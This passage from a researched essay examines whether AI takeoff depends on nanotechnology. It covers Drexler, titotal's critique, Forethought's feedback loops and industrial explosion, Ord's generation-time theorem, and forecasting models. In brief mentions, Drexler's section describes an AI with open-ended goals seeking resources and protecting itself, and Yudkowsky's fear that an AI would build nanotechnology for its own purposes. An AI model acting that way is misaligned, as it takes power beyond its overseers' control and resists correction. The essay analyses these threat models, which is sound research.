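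They add that engineers should be able to do better than natural selection, because selection can usually favour a change only if it helps by itself. Suppose an improvement needs five genes, each carried independently by one organism in ten. Only one organism in 100,000 has all five, so selection has little chance to favour the combination. An engineer can make all five changes at once. The supplement gives a similar reason for the weakness of proteins. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and a loosely held molecule is more likely to survive a random change and do something useful. Designers do not depend on random changes, so they can use stronger materials.

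This is good evidence that molecular factories can exist, but algae are soft and work in water, and Drexler's critics mostly doubted the stiff machines that are supposed to come later. *grey goo is unlikely*, a critical essay, adds that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Self-copying machines that contained much of any rare element would face the same limit outside a factory. The essay also rules out tiny machines that melt their material as most 3D printers do, because large temperature differences cannot last over such short distances.

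An existing example does not show how long a copy will take to develop. People could always see that birds fly, but inventors still spent centuries on flying machines. The argument that nanotechnology would arrive quickly depends on how much of the work an AI could do by thinking.

### How many experiments a better mind would need

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that developing molecular machines would mostly require thinking, with a fairly short period of testing. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they accept that faster thinking alone has limited value, just as a faster car shortens the journey to a shop but not the time spent inside. A faster mind would still have to wait for the tests that Drexler had expected to slow automated design.

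They argue that a more intelligent mind would also find ways to spend less time on experiments. It could get more from old data, replace a slow test with a fast one, or run many rough tests at once. It could also build a device that works whichever of several theories is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment. Most of the genome was mapped in the project's last two years.

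The number of experiments that must be run one after another matters more than the total number. In 2013 Yudkowsky noted that some commercial laboratories delivered custom protein fragments within 72 hours. The table shows how long a project would take if each round of testing took three days or three weeks and the AI needed no time to think.

| Rounds of testing, one after another | Three days each | Three weeks each |
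|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 100 | 10 months | 5.8 years |
| 1,000 | 8.2 years | 58 years |

A faster mind can change these figures only if it needs fewer rounds or finds a way to shorten them. At 10,000 times human speed, which is achievable on existing hardware according to the supplement, three days would feel like 82 years. The mind would have ample time to plan the next test, but it might still fail to predict the result.

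Yudkowsky's 2013 paper uses laboratory opening hours as evidence that thought is usually the scarcer resource. Most laboratories close overnight, so researchers' time must limit their work more than equipment does. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their large machines. This evidence supports only a modest speed-up. A laboratory that uses its equipment eight hours a day could run three times as many experiments if its researchers never slept. After that, it would need more equipment or faster tests.

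The supplement uses Einstein's general relativity as an example of a theory that needed little new data. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured, so careful thinkers could accept it before the eclipse observations of 1919. Chemistry is different because, although physicists have known the relevant laws since the 1920s, the equations can be solved exactly only for the simplest systems, and a real laboratory also contains dirt, stray water and faulty parts.

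### The essay on "diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky had used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for tiny self-copying machines that a superintelligence might build from diamond-like materials. A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) investigated the idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The essay describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project led by Freitas and Merkle that hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its members worked on theory. The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface was too hard to image to tell whether a reaction had worked.

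The project's simulations also gave conflicting results. In an early one, a germanium tool failed four times out of five to leave its pair of carbon atoms on diamond, because the pair was more stable on the tool. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time. titotal found this hard to believe, though a reader replied that atomic vibrations could explain it. titotal guessed that, at the pace of research in 2023, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

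The essay describes placing a single carbon pair as too hard, but the Canadian experiments of 2026 did this reliably on silicon, so the chemistry was easier than the critics feared. The experiments also support titotal's distrust of theory, since the bond energies that the experimenters had calculated suggested many more failures.

Drexler is much more confident about simulation. In his March 2024 essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that existing software "can easily model the required nanoscale machinery". He and titotal are partly discussing different calculations. Software that treats bonds as springs can quickly simulate moving gears and bearings. Chemists need approximate quantum calculations to predict whether a bond will break or form, and titotal reports that good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Designers can avoid some of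 this work by choosing reactions with a wide margin for error, as Drexler proposed for proteins in 1981, but nobody knows whether enough such reactions exist to make a whole factory.

An AI might be better at all these tasks, and titotal expected machine learning to speed up some of them. But people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why experiments failed, unless somebody first built a large automated laboratory without nanotechnology. Readers objected that the essay looked only about a decade ahead and assumed no intelligence explosion, so it did not address the case that worried Yudkowsky. One added that a patient AI could wait weeks for a simulation. Another suggested, against Yudkowsky, that an AI might need more computing power to invent nanotechnology than anyone could supply without already having it.

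Protein folding provides a partial test. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if an AI could solve protein structure prediction by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, but six years later nobody has an assembler. This shows that structure prediction was not the last big obstacle, though it does not refute his prediction, which was about a superintelligence that would not have stopped at proteins. AlphaFold also learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had determined in laboratories over several decades, and no comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis.

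Most of this debate is about whether a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology quickly, and few people have tried to estimate how long it would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes defining one technology precisely, specifying how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then estimating the time or resources they would need to develop it. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could develop nanofactories within a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too, even if nobody can predict how they would think. If the expert-level AIs could not, researchers would at least learn which extra abilities the argument depends on.

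Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space. Drexler uses him as a model of exploratory engineering in a passage that *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes. The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation. An estimate for nanotechnology would have to separate delay caused by lack of thought from delay caused by lack of money, materials and tests.

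### Drexler's later position

Drexler also came to put AI first. According to a review on Fourmilab, in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance* he dropped the word "nanotechnology", which governments and companies had applied to other research, and used "atomically precise manufacturing" instead. The factories the book describes are close to the design in *Nanosystems*.

Drexler then turned to AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) said that early writers had extrapolated from human thinking because the AI of their time was so crude, and that researchers could now reason from real systems. He called the resulting model Comprehensive AI Services in his 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to a Lifeboat Foundation summary, superintelligent ability in this model comes from a growing collection of services that perform particular tasks. One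 of those tasks is to develop new services, so AI can speed up its own development without any single machine redesigning itself.

Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a loop that already exists, in which software helps researchers write code, prepare data and choose experiments, and their research produces better software. Removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain, but removing all of them "would mean a revolution". Like the technical AI in *Engines of Creation*, this loop needs no humanlike mind, but it no longer depends on assemblers.

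In 1986 Drexler thought advanced AI was inevitable because assemblers would make it possible to copy the brain. By 2024 he was arguing almost the reverse, that AI had reopened the way to assemblers by making proteins much easier to design. He still expected a long series of steps from proteins to stiffer materials, with design as the bottleneck and AI determining how fast they happened. But he called AI "pivotal" and physical technologies "secondary", because he thought robots and automated research would have effects broadly similar to those of assemblers.

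By about the beginning of 2026, Drexler had moved nanotechnology to a footnote. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which sums up two years of essays, is mainly about "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems. People would use AI to expand this capacity, then use the larger capacity to improve AI and everything else, so the runaway growth would be in both invention and production. Drexler gives no equation or doubling time for this growth, which makes it hard to compare with the forecasts in *Nanosystems*. In the footnote, he describes atomically precise manufacturing as a longer-term prospect that is physically realistic but not yet credible to most people.

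Drexler's remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about who would be in charge. Drexler accepts that a system with open-ended goals would probably try to gain resources and protect itself, but he denies that very capable AI has to be built that way. He compares the alternative to the organisations that send spacecraft to the Moon, in which many teams do limited jobs and nobody understands the whole. In his account, people would choose to develop nanotechnology with AI's help, whereas Yudkowsky fears that an AI would develop it for its own purposes.

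Some readers doubt Drexler's judgement because of his early optimism about nanotechnology. In the discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one commenter asked why anyone should trust his forecasts given his poor record. Another replied that in 1986 he had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system, and that he has since almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive.

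## 2018 to 2026: physical production in models of AI takeoff

Drexler's recent essays describe growth in production and invention without putting numbers on it. Other researchers have built numerical models of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. None of the main models requires assemblers for takeoff to begin. The models differ on how far AI could improve on existing computers before it needed more chips, factories and power. Only Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, includes nanotechnology as a separate stage.

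### Two earlier models

In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", in which world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. Even the four-year doubling means growth of 19 per cent a year. Christiano argued that before anyone built extremely capable AI, slightly weaker AI would already have transformed the economy. As the educational site AISafety.info points out, a continuous takeoff can still become very fast, and Christiano's version eventually leads to hyperbolic growth, with φ above 1 in the growth equation. Christiano measured takeoff by output, as Hall and Hanson had measured the Singularity, but did not model how factories would multiply.

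Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy centred on computing. It divided AI research and chip design into many tasks. Davidson estimated how much more computing developers would need to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Each task that AI took over made research faster, which shortened the rest of the transition. Davidson's median estimate for the whole transition was about three years. The original settings put full automation around 2040. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and newer data would move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

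### Forethought's three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits the process by which AI improves AI into three loops. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as equivalent to more computing.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
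|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

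Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the work in this order because software research happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. The loops can therefore produce three types of intelligence explosion. The software loop might be enough by itself. If not, software and chip technology together might be, with people still building the factories. A "full-stack" explosion would need all three loops. They estimate that the three types have about a 50, 75 and 90 per cent chance, respectively, of accelerating once AI does the work. They call these estimates, which leave out regulation and conflict, very rough.

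A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the test for software is whether doubling research effort on the same number of chips makes algorithms at least twice as good. If it does, the same chips can run at least twice as many AI researchers, who can then produce the next doubling at least as quickly.

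Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the number of researchers working at once doubles their output, the exponent in the growth equation is φ = 2 − 1/r. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table applies this estimate to a process whose first doubling takes four months.

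| r | φ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 times as long | The fourth doubling takes seven and a half years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | Every doubling takes four months |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 times as long | All further doublings would fit into three years |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 0.61 times as long | All further doublings would fit into ten months |

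The range therefore runs from Yudkowsky's fizzle to his explosion. The calculation also leaves out the training delay. With r at 1.2, the fourth doubling would take less than three months, about the length of one training run. Developers could go faster only if they made changes that do not require a new model, or if each new model brought several doublings.

The evidence for the chip technology loop looks stronger. Historically, each doubling of research inputs has produced about five doublings of the computing that a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer doublings from thinking alone, and even fewer as chips approach physical limits, but still more than one.

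The argument for chip production resembles Drexler's argument for the nanofactory, with robots and chip plants in place of molecular machinery. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so φ is 1 even if nobody improves the design. Any improvement the robots help to make raises φ above 1, unless the difficulty of extracting raw materials grows faster than technology improves. This version doesn't need atomic precision, but each round of production takes years at first instead of hours.

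Physical production matters most if the software loop is weak. In Davidson and colleagues' gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip design aren't enough to cause an explosion, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024. Progress speeds up as factories multiply, until effective compute doubles in months or less. In their bumpy scenario, a software explosion improves AI about a thousandfold, then stalls until industry catches up. In their rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, and AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster.

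The scenarios also favour different countries. The owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States, would control a software explosion. A full-stack explosion would spread power more widely, to countries that can build mines, power stations and factories quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Drexler worried that whoever built the first assembler would gain a sudden lead. So his worry fits the software scenario better than the full-stack one, even though he expected the lead to come from physical production.

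### The industrial explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) distinguish an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion, which correspond closely to runaway growth in intelligence, the rate of invention and productive capacity respectively. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) examine the third in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and go more slowly, because physical work is more varied, data on it is expensive, and a company can copy a trained AI far faster than it can build a robot.

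Davidson and Hadshar begin with AI-directed human labour. AI systems would watch workers through phones or other sensors, advise them in real time and reorganise whole firms. They multiply gains of about twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs, and round the result to tenfold. This would be a one-time gain because people can work only so efficiently. The savings Hanson calculated for free manufacturing were also one-time.

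Robots would then replace the human workers, and factories full of robots would make the parts for more factories and robots, though no single machine would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, assuming the physical technology of 2025 and plenty of AI to control it. The first uses data from US manufacturers, which in 2022 produced goods whose added value was about half the value of their buildings and machines. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management could shorten to a year or less. The second considers a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. The extra cost of building new factories quickly would lengthen this to one or two years, and cheaper labour would bring it back to about one year.

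Both methods assume that a dollar of output could become a dollar of new factory. A soft drink plant cannot make factory equipment, so the economy would first have to shift towards making machines. Elsewhere in the note, Davidson and Hadshar write that the first doublings might take "a few years". Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also concludes from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. This agreement is only limited support, because both estimates start from similar data. A doubling time of one year is close to Hall's 2009 forecast, which also did not depend on fast copying.

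Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They start from about 100,000 humanoid robots and calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion. That is a billion times as many, or 30 doublings. But robots also need factories, mines and power lines, and the world already has many of these. Davidson and Hadshar put the room for growth in world energy use at only 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or about 12 doublings. The final speed depends heavily on the starting point.

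| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Doubling time after 30 doublings | Doubling time after 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a second | 2 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 6 days | 10 weeks |

The figure of less than a second shows that such a learning curve shouldn't be extended so far. Davidson and Hadshar instead base their upper limit on growth speed on animals. They consider doubling times of days or weeks possible because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. If the whole stock of machinery has to grow together, weeks are more plausible than days.

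Energy may set a stricter limit. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a factory powered by solar panels has a minimum doubling time, since the panels must first collect the energy needed to build the next factory. Present-day panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them. Weekly doubling would require panels that generated this energy in less than a week, with enough left over to build everything else. Much thinner panels could do this. A sheet that weighed 100 grams per square metre, took 10 megajoules per kilogram to make and produced an average of 40 watts per square metre would generate the energy used to make it in about seven hours.

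Nanotechnology is the last stage in Davidson and Hadshar's account. Once ordinary robots cannot build any faster, engineers would turn to smaller machines, which can take in material faster for their weight and so copy themselves sooner, as bacteria do. Davidson and Hadshar cite *Nanosystems* for the engineering. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this stage atomically precise manufacturing and argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software.

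In this account, assemblers result from runaway growth rather than cause it. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might instead develop advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion, which would make the first doublings faster. They do not estimate how likely this is or explain how engineers would get from robot factories to molecular ones. Their reason for expecting smaller machines also applies less well to large products because, as Drexler noted, heat and assembly limit how fast they can be made.

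### The time taken by each round

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned whether such loops could head for infinity at all. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard economic model of research:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a positive constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, labour equals the amount of computing, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA and

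A′ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation again, and efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β. Ord points out that what grows is the number of AI workers the computers can run, not each worker's intelligence, and calls the result a "labour explosion".

The equation assumes that each improvement takes effect at once, but a new model or chip must be finished before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. He proves that growth reaches infinity at a definite date only if both the generation times shrink fast enough for an endless series of them to have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit.

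The size of each gain has little effect on whether an AI's score becomes infinite by a finite date. Suppose every round takes three months and squares the AI's score on some scale, from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. After two years the score has 78 digits, but it remains finite on every later date. Now suppose each round adds only one point, but the first takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into six months, and the score grows past any finite number. Yudkowsky's speed explosion is of the second kind, and Ord traces an earlier version to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

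Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that AI would first grow at human speed, then go through a period of shrinking doubling times, then grow exponentially at a much faster rate, and finally level off. Very fast growth could still be dangerous. Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

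The theorem also applies to nanofactories whose copying time keeps shrinking, as in the capital and research model. A minimum copying time, whether 18 months or 10,000 seconds, would keep their growth finite at every date. Assemblers would matter because they could bring the factory loop, which is the slowest, closer to the speed of the software loop.

Ord warns that if an AI's measured ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, many people would wrongly conclude that it was heading for infinity. If the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord therefore recommends that AI companies report their generation times.

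### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models AI research in much more detail. Its AI Futures Model first predicts when companies will have an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It then follows the growth of software efficiency, S, which multiplies the available computing:

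S′ = TXS^(1−β)

X is the rate at which a company can run experiments. T is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. As in Ord's equation, β measures how much harder improvements become to find. X depends on both coding labour and computing, and neither can fully replace the other. Even unlimited coding labour would therefore speed up research only by a finite factor, which the modellers put anywhere between 2 and about 200. Experiments limit growth here much as laboratory tests limit Drexler's design systems, although these experiments run on computers.

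Better taste can still cause runaway progress if each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Each doubling then takes less time than the last. This happened in 38 per cent of simulations with one set of parameters from the first version, in December 2025. In the median case, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the one before if only taste improved. Many runs in which taste alone was not enough to speed up the doublings still reached superintelligence, because companies kept buying more chips.

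The model takes the growth of computing from a forecast, so better AI does not speed up the building of chip factories. Sandberg's objection to Kurzweil's fixed schedule for spending on computers applies here too. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the gap, and in its mid-2026 update one of the forecasters judged that including automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". The update also began to simulate the time needed for training runs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

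METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives similar results with eight parameters instead of 33. Its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032. In most runs, AI efficiency rises by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 million by 2035, even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. The projection assumes that computing continues to grow at its current rate, which requires the people and machines that make chips to keep up.

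### All the versions compared

The table compares the main versions. Most of the recent models include the kind of feedback in Drexler's loop, but the assembler is no longer central to it.

| Version | What grows | What limits it | Expected speed | Are assemblers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Rate of invention, with productive capacity | Experiments, energy, matter and finally natural law | Replicators copy themselves in 17 minutes; many fields soon reach their limits | Yes |
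| Kurzweil, 2005 | Knowledge and machine intelligence | Spending on computers and the physics of computing | Doubling times keep shrinking; Singularity in 2045 | Expected, though only better computers are essential |
| Hall, 2009 | World output | Energy, cooling and labour | Output grows by 70 to 100% a year | No, but they could drive it |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Intelligence | Diminishing returns to better thinking | Possibly far faster than the economy | No |
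| Christiano, 2018 | World output | How quickly AI spreads through the economy | Output doubles in four years, later in one | No |
| Davidson, 2023 | Share of cognitive work that AI can do | Computing and research effort | About three years from 20% to all of it | No |
| Forethought, software alone | AI software | Returns to research and training time | Could take only months | No |
| Forethought, full stack | AI software, chip quality and number of chips | Time to build factories, then energy | Slow at first, later doubling in months or less | No |
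| Forethought, industrial explosion | Productive capacity | Time to build factories, energy and materials | Doubling in about a year, later perhaps in weeks | Only in the last stage |
| AI Futures Model | AI software and research ability | Computing for experiments and training | About two years from automated coder to superintelligence, in two forecasters' medians of late 2025 | No |

The two-year figure includes the forecasters' own allowance for automated hardware research and production, which the model leaves out.

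### AI first, nanotechnology later

Around 2009, Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* predicted that human-level AI would come first, in roughly ten years, and molecular nanotechnology ten years after that, or about 2019 and 2029. The writer, probably Hall, called this a futurist's intuition and gave no calculation. He also thought Drexler's prediction of automated design had already come true, since he had himself written a program in the 1990s that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they should carry out. By 2009, most people no longer counted such tools as AI.

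The forecast had the order right, but its date for AI was too early. The best systems of 2019 could not do an engineer's job. According to Binder, by August 2026 AI had produced original proofs of long-standing mathematical problems, and researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The forecast's date for nanotechnology is still more than two years away, but the Canadian carbon experiments remain very far from an assembler.

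How much AI speeds up AI research is harder to establish. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which programmers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought the figure too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold speed-up in an April 2026 survey. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project settled on an estimate that AI doubles coding speed. If coding is half the work and the rest does not change, making coding four times as fast makes research as a whole only 1.6 times as fast.

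Kokotajlo assumes that the amount by which the factor exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. Reaching 20 would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the first half of 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Google DeepMind's evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration in the company's own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that models had begun to help build their successors, according to *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By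 late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These statements do not necessarily conflict. AI could do a large share of the work while the rate of progress stays the same, if the remaining problems are getting harder. Hanson described chip design this way in 1998. The October report is better evidence about the rate, since Brin and Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of it, but the report cannot rule out an acceleration that began afterwards.

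Physical industry shows much less sign of a loop. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and they expect this to fall to one year after full automation. Products in great demand, such as solar panels and electric cars, have doubled in about two years, but people built the factories. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote in 2025. AI already helps to design proteins and operate microscopes, but scientists still have to make a new molecular tool to test it, and then wait for the result.

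Foresight's ten-year gap may therefore be too short, unless AI can develop nanotechnology without first transforming industry. In Davidson and Hadshar's usual order, robots would have to take over building factories before molecular machines did, and as of December 2026 people still build the factories that make robots.
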